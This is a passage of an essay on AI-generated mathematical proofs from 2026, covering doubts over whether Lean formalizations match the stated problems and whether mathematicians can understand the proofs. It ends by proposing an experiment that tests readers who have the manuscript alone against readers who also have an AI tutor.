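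Even when a computer check succeeds, it can be unclear what the check has shown. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, had a related fault. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study in which Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the one in the paper. Hansen thought the Lean proof did solve the problem, but a reader of the paper would have studied a different argument.

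Several mathematicians say they can't follow the new proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that a colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, though Hector Pasten in Chile found that the papers he looked at cited earlier work better than others did. According to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, one of the October proofs simplified the number theorist Dongryul Kim's own research, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), another summary of the article, adds that the proof concerned a special case of the Hodge conjecture and that experts hadn't finished checking it in late November.

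In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced an AI proof, written in Lean, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. Vedomosti reported that experts were still assessing the proof, while 72news.ru reported that researchers had already verified it. Alpöge said it was strange that answers now often come before explanations.

These reports are much weaker evidence of a limit on human understanding than they seem. The October results had been public for less than two months, and even a proof written by a human can take years to understand. Experts needed about three years to work through Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which he posted in 2002 and 2003. Quanta Magazine notes that even before AI, no human had fully understood the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that runs to tens of thousands of pages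 by many authors.

OpenAI's model was also being used to solve problems, not to teach. For most of the results it used the equivalent of about three hours of computing, and nobody reports that it tested its explanations on readers. An exception among the October papers suggests that effort on the writing may help. That paper shows that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the primes are spaced, can't lie in a region that mathematicians had been unable to rule out. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says that people edited the paper to make it readable. Leech and colleagues could state in a sentence that its main contribution is to make two existing methods compatible, and they link to further work that builds on it. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London said the later proof of the full Riemann hypothesis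 rests on structures humans had built, so at least some of its parts should be familiar to experts.

But using a theorem doesn't prove that one understands it, as Kim's case shows. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in the 372 results if they came to understand them. That suggests measuring understanding by whether people can do new things with the ideas. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, compares proofs with computer programs. He recalls studying how programmers understand code by recording them thinking aloud as they maintained it. Maintenance is a good test of understanding because it is hard to change a program safely without knowing what each part is for.

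Researchers could test readers of a proof in a similar way, by removing one of the theorem's assumptions and asking which step fails and whether another argument could replace it. One group would get only the manuscript, while the other would spend the same number of hours with the manuscript and an AI that could answer their questions and ask its own. If both groups did badly, researchers still wouldn't know whether the proof was beyond the readers or the AI was a poor teacher. If the second group did much better, bad explanation would account for at least part of what had looked like a limit on human understanding.
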